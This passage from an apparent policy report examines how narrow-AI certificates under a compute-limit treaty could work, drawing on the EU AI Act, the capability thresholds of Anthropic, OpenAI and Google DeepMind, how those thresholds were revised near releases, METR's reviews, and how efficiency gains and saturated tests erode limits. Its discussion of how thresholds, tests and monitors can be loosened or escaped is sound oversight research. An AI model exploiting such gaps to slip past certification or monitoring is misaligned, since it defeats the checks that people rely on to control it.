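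The indicator can be wrong in either direction. A model above the line isn't general-purpose if, exceptionally, it lacks significant generality, and a model below it is general-purpose if it has that generality. The European Commission gives eight examples of models that took 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the threshold, but can still be narrow:

- **Speech and sound:** models that transcribe speech, read text aloud, compose music or make sound effects. They can generate language, so the indicator marks them as general-purpose, but they are narrow if they do only that one job competently.
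- **Image repair:** models that sharpen images or fill in missing parts. The Commission treats these as meeting the indicator too, although they work from images and the indicator refers to making images from text.
- **Games and physical systems:** models that play chess or video games, or that simulate the weather. If they generate no language and make no images or video from text, they don't meet the indicator at all.

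A protein model that produced only molecular structures would be in the same position as the weather model. Our example model answers questions in words and took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so the company would have to argue that the model is an exception. The eight examples give limited help, because each assumes that the model can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, and none covers a model that is excellent in one field and gets 35% in the others. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that "significant generality" remains undefined. The company's best argument may rest on the word "competently", since a model that gets about two in three answers wrong in other fields is hardly competent in them.

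A wrong classification also matters less in Europe, where the developer has to write documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Under a halt, the same mistake could stop the model from being built.

### Contesting a presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act has a more formal procedure for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which it presumes to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure or of learning that the model will reach it, which can be before training starts. The developer may argue in the notification that the model is an exception.

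The developer bears the burden of proof. The European Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results and advises adding details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools. To rebut the presumption, the developer's arguments must "manifestly" call it into question. Before rejecting them, the Commission sends the developer a draft decision and lets it see the file and respond. The Commission gives reasons whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

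The developer's extra duties continue while the Commission decides, and end when the Commission informs the developer that it accepts the arguments. If the relevant facts later change substantially, the developer must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its decision. Developers of models that the Commission has individually designated as equivalent to the most advanced have a separate route. They can request a reassessment after six months, but they need new reasons.

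Much of this would carry over to a narrow-AI certificate. The protein company could submit forecasts from a smaller model before training, and would have to report any later finding that two days of extra training raised the score to 55%. But a European developer can sell its model during the dispute if it performs the extra duties, whereas under a halt the model would stay illegal until the regulator decided.

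### Objections to discretion

Discretion can favour companies with good connections. A large laboratory can pay for months of tests, while a university group with a similar protein model may not be able to afford a contested review. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help the university. If the regulator certified one model at 38% because it failed every practical programming task, the next applicant could run the same tasks and ask for the same treatment. The European procedure entitles the developer to reasons but does not mention publishing them. A regulator could publish the tests and results while withholding the company's training methods.

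The 25 full reviews in the earlier example would also take a team of five examiners almost a year, because they need 250 examiner-weeks. The law could set a limit of, say, twelve weeks, but the regulator would need about 21 examiners to meet it if all the applications arrived together. The law must also specify what happens when the regulator misses the deadline. If applications were approved automatically, a staff shortage would lead to false certificates, but automatic refusal would let officials block a model by doing nothing. Refusal seems safer, provided the company can appeal to a court or a second panel that has its own deadline.

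The hardest objection to answer is that, under a treaty, an American inspector could repeat a Chinese test and compare the score with 30%, but couldn't repeat a judgement in the same way. If Chinese examiners certify a Chinese model at 43% after a full review, the Americans may suspect favouritism even if the review was honest. Agreed methods would reduce the suspicion, but even the EU has been slow to develop them. The Commission warned in 2025 that outside evaluators might at first use inconsistent methods. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had still not requested technical standards for general-purpose models.

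A treaty could limit the problem by allowing judgement only on borderline models. Models at 25% or below would pass automatically, and no official could certify one above 45%. Examiners from both countries would test any model in between and exchange written reasons, and it would get a certificate only if both sides agreed. This would prevent either side from certifying a dangerous model alone, though each could still block the other's harmless models out of spite.

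## How AI developers have set, applied and revised their capability thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind began testing their models against written thresholds for dangerous capabilities in 2023 and 2024. A model that crosses one of these thresholds usually needs more safeguards before the company sells it, whereas a model above a narrow-AI ceiling gets no certificate. But like these companies, a certifier would have to decide how to word a threshold, what to do when tests can't show whether a model has crossed it, and whether to move it when a model gets close.

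### How the three frameworks work

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

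The first version also had a numerical safety margin. Anthropic had to test its models whenever their effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests had to leave a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed would still be below the threshold with six times the effective compute. This left some room for error, since the next test was due at four times. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing isn't mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

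OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and persuasion. The company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the grades to two, High and Critical. A High model "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and a Critical one could introduce unprecedented ones. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. An internal safety group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

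In May 2024, Google DeepMind introduced critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without protective measures. It also tests models against a lower alert level, which is meant to give warning before a model can cross the critical level unnoticed between tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for helping with cyberattacks. Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level and responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. More recently, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon listed both critical levels for automating machine-learning research as not reached, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

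A certifier could use an alert level for models that developers keep updating. If the ceiling is 40% and an update might add ten points, the alert level should be 30% or lower. With a score of 35%, the protein model would keep its certificate, but its developer would have to submit each update for testing before release.

The companies' thresholds describe abilities rather than test scores. Anthropic's main weapons threshold, for example, covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. At all three companies, employees judge from test results whether a model meets a threshold's description.

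### When tests could not rule out danger

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require "an affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to release the model. In May 2025 Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore released Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which include filters against weapons-related requests and stronger security against theft of the weights.

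OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. The company treated the system as High for biological and chemical risks, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

A year later, OpenAI reached the same kind of verdict about its upper grade, Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements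 and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. It did not abandon the model, which became GPT-6 Astra.

In all three cases, when the company seriously doubted that the model was below the threshold, it acted as if the model had crossed it. A cautious certifier would want the same rule. But the rule cost these companies far less than it would cost an applicant for a certificate, because they could still sell their models. Suppose safeguards reduce a model's revenue by 2%. A company that admits it can't rule out danger loses that 2%, but if the same admission halted the model, the company would lose all the revenue. The companies' caution is therefore weak evidence that applicants would be equally frank when they had much more to lose.

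After a developer decides to add safeguards, it also has to apply them everywhere people use the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic left these filters off its contractors' chats for eleven months. The figures come from the company's own August 2026 risk report. A careful decision about the threshold wouldn't have caught this, so a regulator issuing conditional certificates would need to inspect the developer's systems regularly.

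### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Such a model could lead to every other dangerous ability arriving sooner. Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper level if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

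In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower level, but said that ruling this level out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, explained why in an outside review. According to METR's updated review, Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to automate research relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff who used them, because the models were already near the top of the company's tests. METR found that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

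METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that arrived after Opus 4.6's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A certifier deciding whether to allow a training run couldn't wait for such evidence.

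Later in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced the two levels with one. The new level was defined partly by whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling overall progress or doubling what each researcher gets done. In April, Anthropic said it meant overall progress.

A calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows that the two readings are far apart. AI progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If these matter equally and the amount of computing stays the same, the pace of discovery rises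 with the square root of labour, so AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as productive. A company whose researchers had become three times as productive would therefore meet the threshold on one reading but not the other.

Anthropic measures overall progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method. Anthropic's version includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic plots the scores against time and fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one measures the acceleration. If the best score rose by 10 points a year before that date and 20 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 2.

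When Anthropic applied this method to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the trend had become noticeably steeper. The company still concluded that the model was below the threshold, because it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It based this mainly on interviews with the people who had made the advances, and admitted that it could say little about them publicly. The index could show an acceleration but not its cause, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's explanation for it.

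Anthropic revised the definition again in July 2026. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also met if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" two years of progress in one, double the old rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so doubled progress would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year.

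The July revision also specified that AI does not cross the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools restore the old rate. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, but the overall trend is unchanged. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend gives little cause to expect runaway acceleration, which the threshold is meant to detect. It also concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

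Anthropic soon had to apply the new wording to a close case. In the public version of its August risk report, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

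Anthropic's measures also showed different amounts of improvement for an internal model called Model 2. The blogger Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's index, about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic deliberately gave it fewer general skills because it was for internal work. If so, a certifier who looked only at the general index would have missed most of the improvement in the most concerning ability.

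In November METR published a broader study, for which Anthropic gave it access to much of its internal data. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) A threshold of 2 is well inside that range, so whether it has been met depends on the burden of proof. Under the 2024 approach, Anthropic would have had to argue that it was safely below the threshold, which this estimate could hardly support, whereas under the 2026 wording the threshold is met if Anthropic determines that it is.

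In a securities filing early that month, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, read it and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on the overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

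The words "observe or expect" let Anthropic count the threshold as met before the evidence from current models was conclusive. That is useful in a warning system, but a certification rule would have to specify how much weight to give a forecast. If a small version of the protein model suggests that the full one will score 42%, above the 40% ceiling, the regulator could refuse to allow the training run, or allow it and test the model during training. If the rule included expected scores without specifying which response to take, each government could choose whichever suited it.

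### Which way the revisions went

The table lists the main changes to the three frameworks. Some moved a threshold, and others changed the tests or the safeguards attached to it.

| Company and date | Change | Direction | Was a model near the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | The ability to replicate and survive autonomously leads to more tests, not automatically to stronger safeguards | Loosened | Unclear |
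| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | Loosened | Unclear, but the last tests had been three days late |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A case that the model is far from the line replaces fixed tests and the sixfold buffer | Tightened on proof, loosened on numbers | Unclear |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | New threshold for helping states' weapons programmes | Tightened | No |
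| Anthropic, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Loosened | Yes, Claude Opus 4 was two months away |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Four grades become two | Reworded | Yes, models were approaching High for biology |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion leaves the framework | Loosened | No, earlier models had rated Medium |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system | Loosened | Yes, for biology |
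| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders | Loosened | Yes, Claude Opus 4 came out eight days later |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New critical level for harmful manipulation | Tightened | Unclear |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The promise to pause gives way to company plans and advice for the industry | Loosened | Yes, Claude Opus 4.6 was hard to rule out |
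| Anthropic, April 2026 | Doubling refers to overall progress, not researchers' productivity | Reworded | Yes, Mythos Preview came out that month |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | The threshold for novel weapons focuses on replacing scarce experts | Reworded, and narrower | Unclear |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI that only offsets a slowdown doesn't count | Reworded, and narrower | Yes, models may have crossed by 15 July |

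Four of the seven plain loosenings came when a model was near a threshold, while neither of the plain tightenings clearly did. This timing fits commercial pressure but is weak evidence of it on its own. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026 while also releasing new models, so almost any revision would have come close to a release. The July rewording also did not put the company clearly below the threshold, since a week later METR still thought the threshold had plausibly been crossed.

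The companies' reasons for the changes vary in quality. Anthropic said it lengthened the interval between tests because the three-month deadline had pushed its teams to test often rather than well. It had let its last tests run late to improve elicitation, which is at least consistent with that explanation. When it removed insiders from the threats its security standard covers, it argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that a few employees able to steal the model hardly changed the risk. This may be right, but Anthropic adopted the argument when it was about to apply the standard to Opus 4, and an outsider can't tell whether it would have reached the same view a year earlier.

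OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The company planned to address persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing and quoted the old Critical threshold, which covered content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their interests. Five months later, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework. The two companies were looking at similar models but disagreed about whether to include the danger, and better testing would not have resolved that disagreement.

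The February 2026 rewrite was the largest change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that the company can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

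A promise is bad if keeping it would make the world more dangerous, but the risk that rivals would carry on was foreseeable in 2023. Mowshowitz accepts some relaxation of the rules, because rules that nobody can ever relax tend to start out weak, but he wants a much higher bar for it, especially in response to a pending event. He now expects companies to change or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a model as having crossed it when the model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold.

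If that prediction is right, the companies' thresholds prompt discussion more than they set limits. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly says that OpenAI's 2025 revision "isn't much of a commitment" because the required level of assurance is vague. OpenAI had also not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities. But prompting discussion can still change what a company does, as it did with Astra.

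### What happens when a rival goes first

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

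Anthropic's earlier policies contained a similar escape clause, and the 2026 version takes competitors into account in its main commitments. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research) in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments of their own, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

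Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and one rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic's first promise to delay doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't in the lead, and the second doesn't apply because not all its competitors are safe. Neither promise would require Anthropic to delay, even though the rival's weak safeguards give more reason for concern. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

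Anthropic puts some limits on arguments based on added risk. If its decision to go ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. The report must also describe the absolute risk and compare Anthropic's safeguards with those of its competitors.

These clauses leave the capability threshold unchanged but make the response to crossing it depend on what rivals do. For a narrow-AI certificate, the response is to refuse certification, so a clause of this kind would let through a model above the ceiling once someone else had released a comparable one. A nominally absolute ceiling would then rise with the frontier, and the least careful developer would decide when. A treaty is supposed to make such a clause unnecessary by binding the rivals as well. But if an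 important country stayed outside, companies within the treaty would make the same argument to their own governments, and it would be just as strong.

### Would an outside certifier do better?

AI developers earn money from the models they pass. An outside certifier wouldn't, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating the models was low, but a certifier with no stake in a low score would have had less reason to omit these techniques.

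An independent review is less useful when the reviewers have little access to evidence, and METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much the terms can vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the text, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR saw far more for the November study of research speed, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

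A law could give a certifier the right to see everything and publish its verdict without the company's consent, but it couldn't easily remove the reason for the redactions. Details of how a company trains its best models would help competitors, and under a halt they might help someone build a forbidden model in secret. If American examiners passed a model on evidence they couldn't share, Chinese examiners would get the conclusion without most of the grounds for it, as METR's readers did.

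Some of the companies' difficulties should be milder for a narrow-AI certifier. Anthropic had to rely on a survey partly because its models had become too capable for its tests. Many existing questions are neither too easy nor too hard for models near a ceiling of 30% or 40% outside their field, so the certifier should find it easier to write a test that distinguishes between them. It also wouldn't have to establish what caused a rise in ability. If the protein model scores 55% after two days of extra training, the result is the same whether people or AI systems designed that training.

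A certifier would still have trouble wording its thresholds. Anthropic needed three versions of its definition of doubled progress in less than five months, even though its staff and reviewers had no obvious wish to exploit gaps in the wording. A certifier would be writing for companies whose lawyers would look for such gaps, because a company's whole investment would depend on the result. Worked examples in the rule would help.

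An outside body would also face pressure to reinterpret the ceiling in the middle of a case, for example from a ministry that wanted a national champion to succeed or a hospital that wanted a promising medical model. Unlike the companies, it would have some protection, because a ceiling that applies to every applicant is harder to adjust quietly for one of them. The law could strengthen this protection by applying any looser wording only to models submitted after the change, and by requiring a delay of perhaps six months before the change took effect. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to judge its models of 15 July 2026 by the definition it had used before 8 July.

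## Whether a test score keeps its meaning as methods improve

An unchanged threshold can let through more dangerous models two years after it was set. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of FLOP. Users may add tools or extra training to a model after it is certified. A test may also stop separating strong models from weaker ones once most score close to full marks. These changes affect some kinds of threshold more than others, so some may need repeated adjustment even if others can be left alone.

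### What 10^24 operations will buy in three years

DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and took about four times the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP to train. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a training run at the limit can match R1 about fifteen months later, in the spring of 2026.

The older estimate is roughly threefold a year. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI compared the training compute of language models released since 2012 with how well the models predicted text. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, quotes two similar figures. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold, and Gundlach and colleagues got about threefold from the falling prices of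 open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

In their later paper on the index, Ho and colleagues arrived at about sixfold by a different method. They isolated the effect of compute by using families of Llama models, which Meta had trained with the same methods at different sizes. Ten times more compute raised capability by about 0.39 units on their scale. They then estimated that improvements in methods alone had raised the capability of the leading models by about 0.30 units a year. At the rate measured for Llama, a developer would need about six times more compute to gain that much.

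The result depends heavily on the exchange rate. Across the three Llama families, the plausible yearly gain ranges from nothing to 50-fold. The Llama 3.1 family alone gives about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that figure but saw no strong reason to exclude it. The other two families give fourfold and fivefold, much closer to the older work. Threefold to sixfold seems a reasonable range for planning, though the true figure could fall outside it.

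The table applies both rates to a run of 10^24 FLOP. The lower rows assume that a ban on research halves the speed of progress, so three years bring as much progress as eighteen months would without the ban.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After three years, a 10^24 run matches a run today of | Years until it matches a run today of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| Sixfold | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 |
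| Threefold, at half speed | 5.2 × 10^24 | 8.4 |
| Sixfold, at half speed | 1.5 × 10^25 | 5.1 |

The last column matters because Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports the statement and attributes it to Kaplan. At sixfold progress, a run at the treaty's limit could match today's 10^26 FLOP runs by mid-2029.

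IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Anthropic's statement that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs, and adds that some of them had advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, cited in the report, attributes much of the recent gain to better algorithms and warns that a 10^26 threshold can miss capable models. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

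The disclosure worried some supporters of a halt. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on counting compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that a claim about "most" models allows for the strongest having used more compute. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods would let a copy be trained with a third of that, 10^26 FLOP, which is still a hundred times the treaty's limit. The reply is fair, but if methods improve sixfold a year, a hundredfold margin lasts only 2.6 years, as the table shows.

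To keep the strongest permitted model at today's level, officials would have to lower the limit to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years if methods improve threefold a year, or to 4.6 × 10^21 if they improve sixfold. The second figure is below 10^22, where the draft treaty requires no approval or monitoring. Unlike a ceiling on ability, a compute limit that nobody revises will therefore permit stronger models as methods improve. A narrow-AI scheme that uses such a limit to select models for examination will miss more of the models it was meant to examine.

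### How far a research ban would slow the drift

The MIRI draft would also ban some research into better training methods. The half-speed rows in the table only illustrate what such a ban might achieve. Its real effect depends partly on how much past progress in algorithms relied on data centres getting larger, a question that Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* raises. If researchers need large experiments to find better methods, a treaty that restricts chips will slow them even when inspectors can't see their work.

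A limit on training size may also reduce the benefit of existing methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. In another, a company that measures a yearly gain of about threefold while its training runs grow would find only 2.5-fold if it kept their size constant. Over three years, that would reduce the total gain from 27-fold to about 16-fold. Davidson thinks the correction is small if companies measure progress every few months. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate at every scale because they lacked the data to test that assumption, so their sixfold figure may be too high for runs capped at 10^24 FLOP.

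A partial restriction would probably delay progress more than prevent it. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies shift computing power away from research that makes AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They expect this to be too little on its own and would use the year to set up something more durable.

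A research ban cannot remove knowledge that laboratories already have. If Anthropic is right that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, some of its methods are presumably unknown to them. A developer who learned those methods from a former employee could get a stronger model from 10^24 FLOP without doing any new research. Even with a ban, the limit would still need to come down over time, though probably more slowly than without one.

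### Gains after the examination

Users can improve a model after it is certified. The best recent evidence on how much further training can add comes from general models. Kaplan published it to show why a limit on pretraining loss can miss large gains. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's paper. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

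| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but comes third on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same effect, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal loss.

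On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3 scores 2.51 at its highest reasoning setting. Based on the average rate at which Llama models' scores rose with compute, a developer would need about 80 times more compute to close that gap through compute alone. This estimate is rough, ranging from about 40 to nearly 500 times depending on the Llama family used, but even the low end exceeds the five- to twentyfold gains that Heim and Koessler cite for improving a finished model.

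A customer with two days and a few chips couldn't repeat what OpenAI did to produce o3. A protein model also has less general knowledge to build on than GPT-4o, so it would probably gain less from the same effort. But the comparison shows that examiners can't predict a model's eventual strength from its early training, so a certificate that allowed further training without a new test would be risky.

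Pretraining loss would be a poor substitute for that test. According to oaoage, Kaplan points out that a company can change its loss by adjusting the training data or the format of the evaluation, and that a limit might push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Laboratories also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their curves but not the loss values. Kaplan would track several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a limit on loss would do some good but prefer other ways to slow development. They note that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would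 make it look weaker than it was.

Like any compute limit, a cap on further training becomes looser as training methods become more efficient. The MIRI draft allows 10^23 FLOP of further training for existing models. If efficiency improves threefold a year and the gain applies to further training too, that allowance will in three years be equivalent to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP at today's efficiency, which is more than the draft would allow for training a new model today.

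Better tools can raise a model's score without changing the model. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts for models with low and high elicitation on tests of software engineering, hacking and AI research. The high forecasts allow for better prompts, tools and scaffolds (programs that let a model work through a task in steps). A certifier could make a similar forecast for the life of a certificate. If such tools added three points a year to the protein model's 35%, its score would reach 38% after one year and 41% after two, exceeding a 40% ceiling before a two-year certificate expired.

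The hardest case is a narrow model connected to a general one. If biologists let a general assistant that scores 90% outside biology call a protein model as a tool, the combined system also scores about 90% there, but retesting the protein model alone would show no change. Almost any program can be used as a tool, so a rule that counted such connections against the protein model would leave few narrow models to certify. It makes more sense to regulate the connection through the general model, which supplies the general ability. The certifier should still check whether the two models together are better at designing toxins than either is alone, since the assistant might replace the expert needed to use the protein model.

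The main threat to a fixed ceiling on ability is that a model's score can rise after certification as methods improve. A ceiling of 40% can keep its meaning for years even if a particular model's score of 35% goes out of date in months, which retesting would reveal.

### Tests that run out at the top

Tests often become too easy for new models soon after researchers publish them. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a broad knowledge test that models have saturated, meaning their scores have levelled off near the top. The best score on its harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, was 13.4% when the test came out in early 2025, but Google's Gemini 3.1 later reached 44.7%.

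METR tried to avoid this problem by measuring the length of tasks a model can complete instead of its share of right answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model is expected to complete half the time, where length is how long a human expert needs. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has people and models attempt them, then fits a curve that relates each model's chance of success to the human time.

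This scale has no maximum, but METR can measure long time horizons only if it has long enough tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In a February progress report, METR called the new set "nearly saturated". In May, it estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the tasks were that long, according to The Decoder, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

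The top of that range is more than six times the bottom. In November, METR published a new set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models' horizon on that set doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the range for Mythos Preview covers nearly ten months of progress.

Longer tasks restored some resolution, but the title of the November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure". METR had also added tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. A test limited to work that a computer can mark would miss this weakness and would concentrate on coding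 and mathematics, where reinforcement learning has raised scores most.

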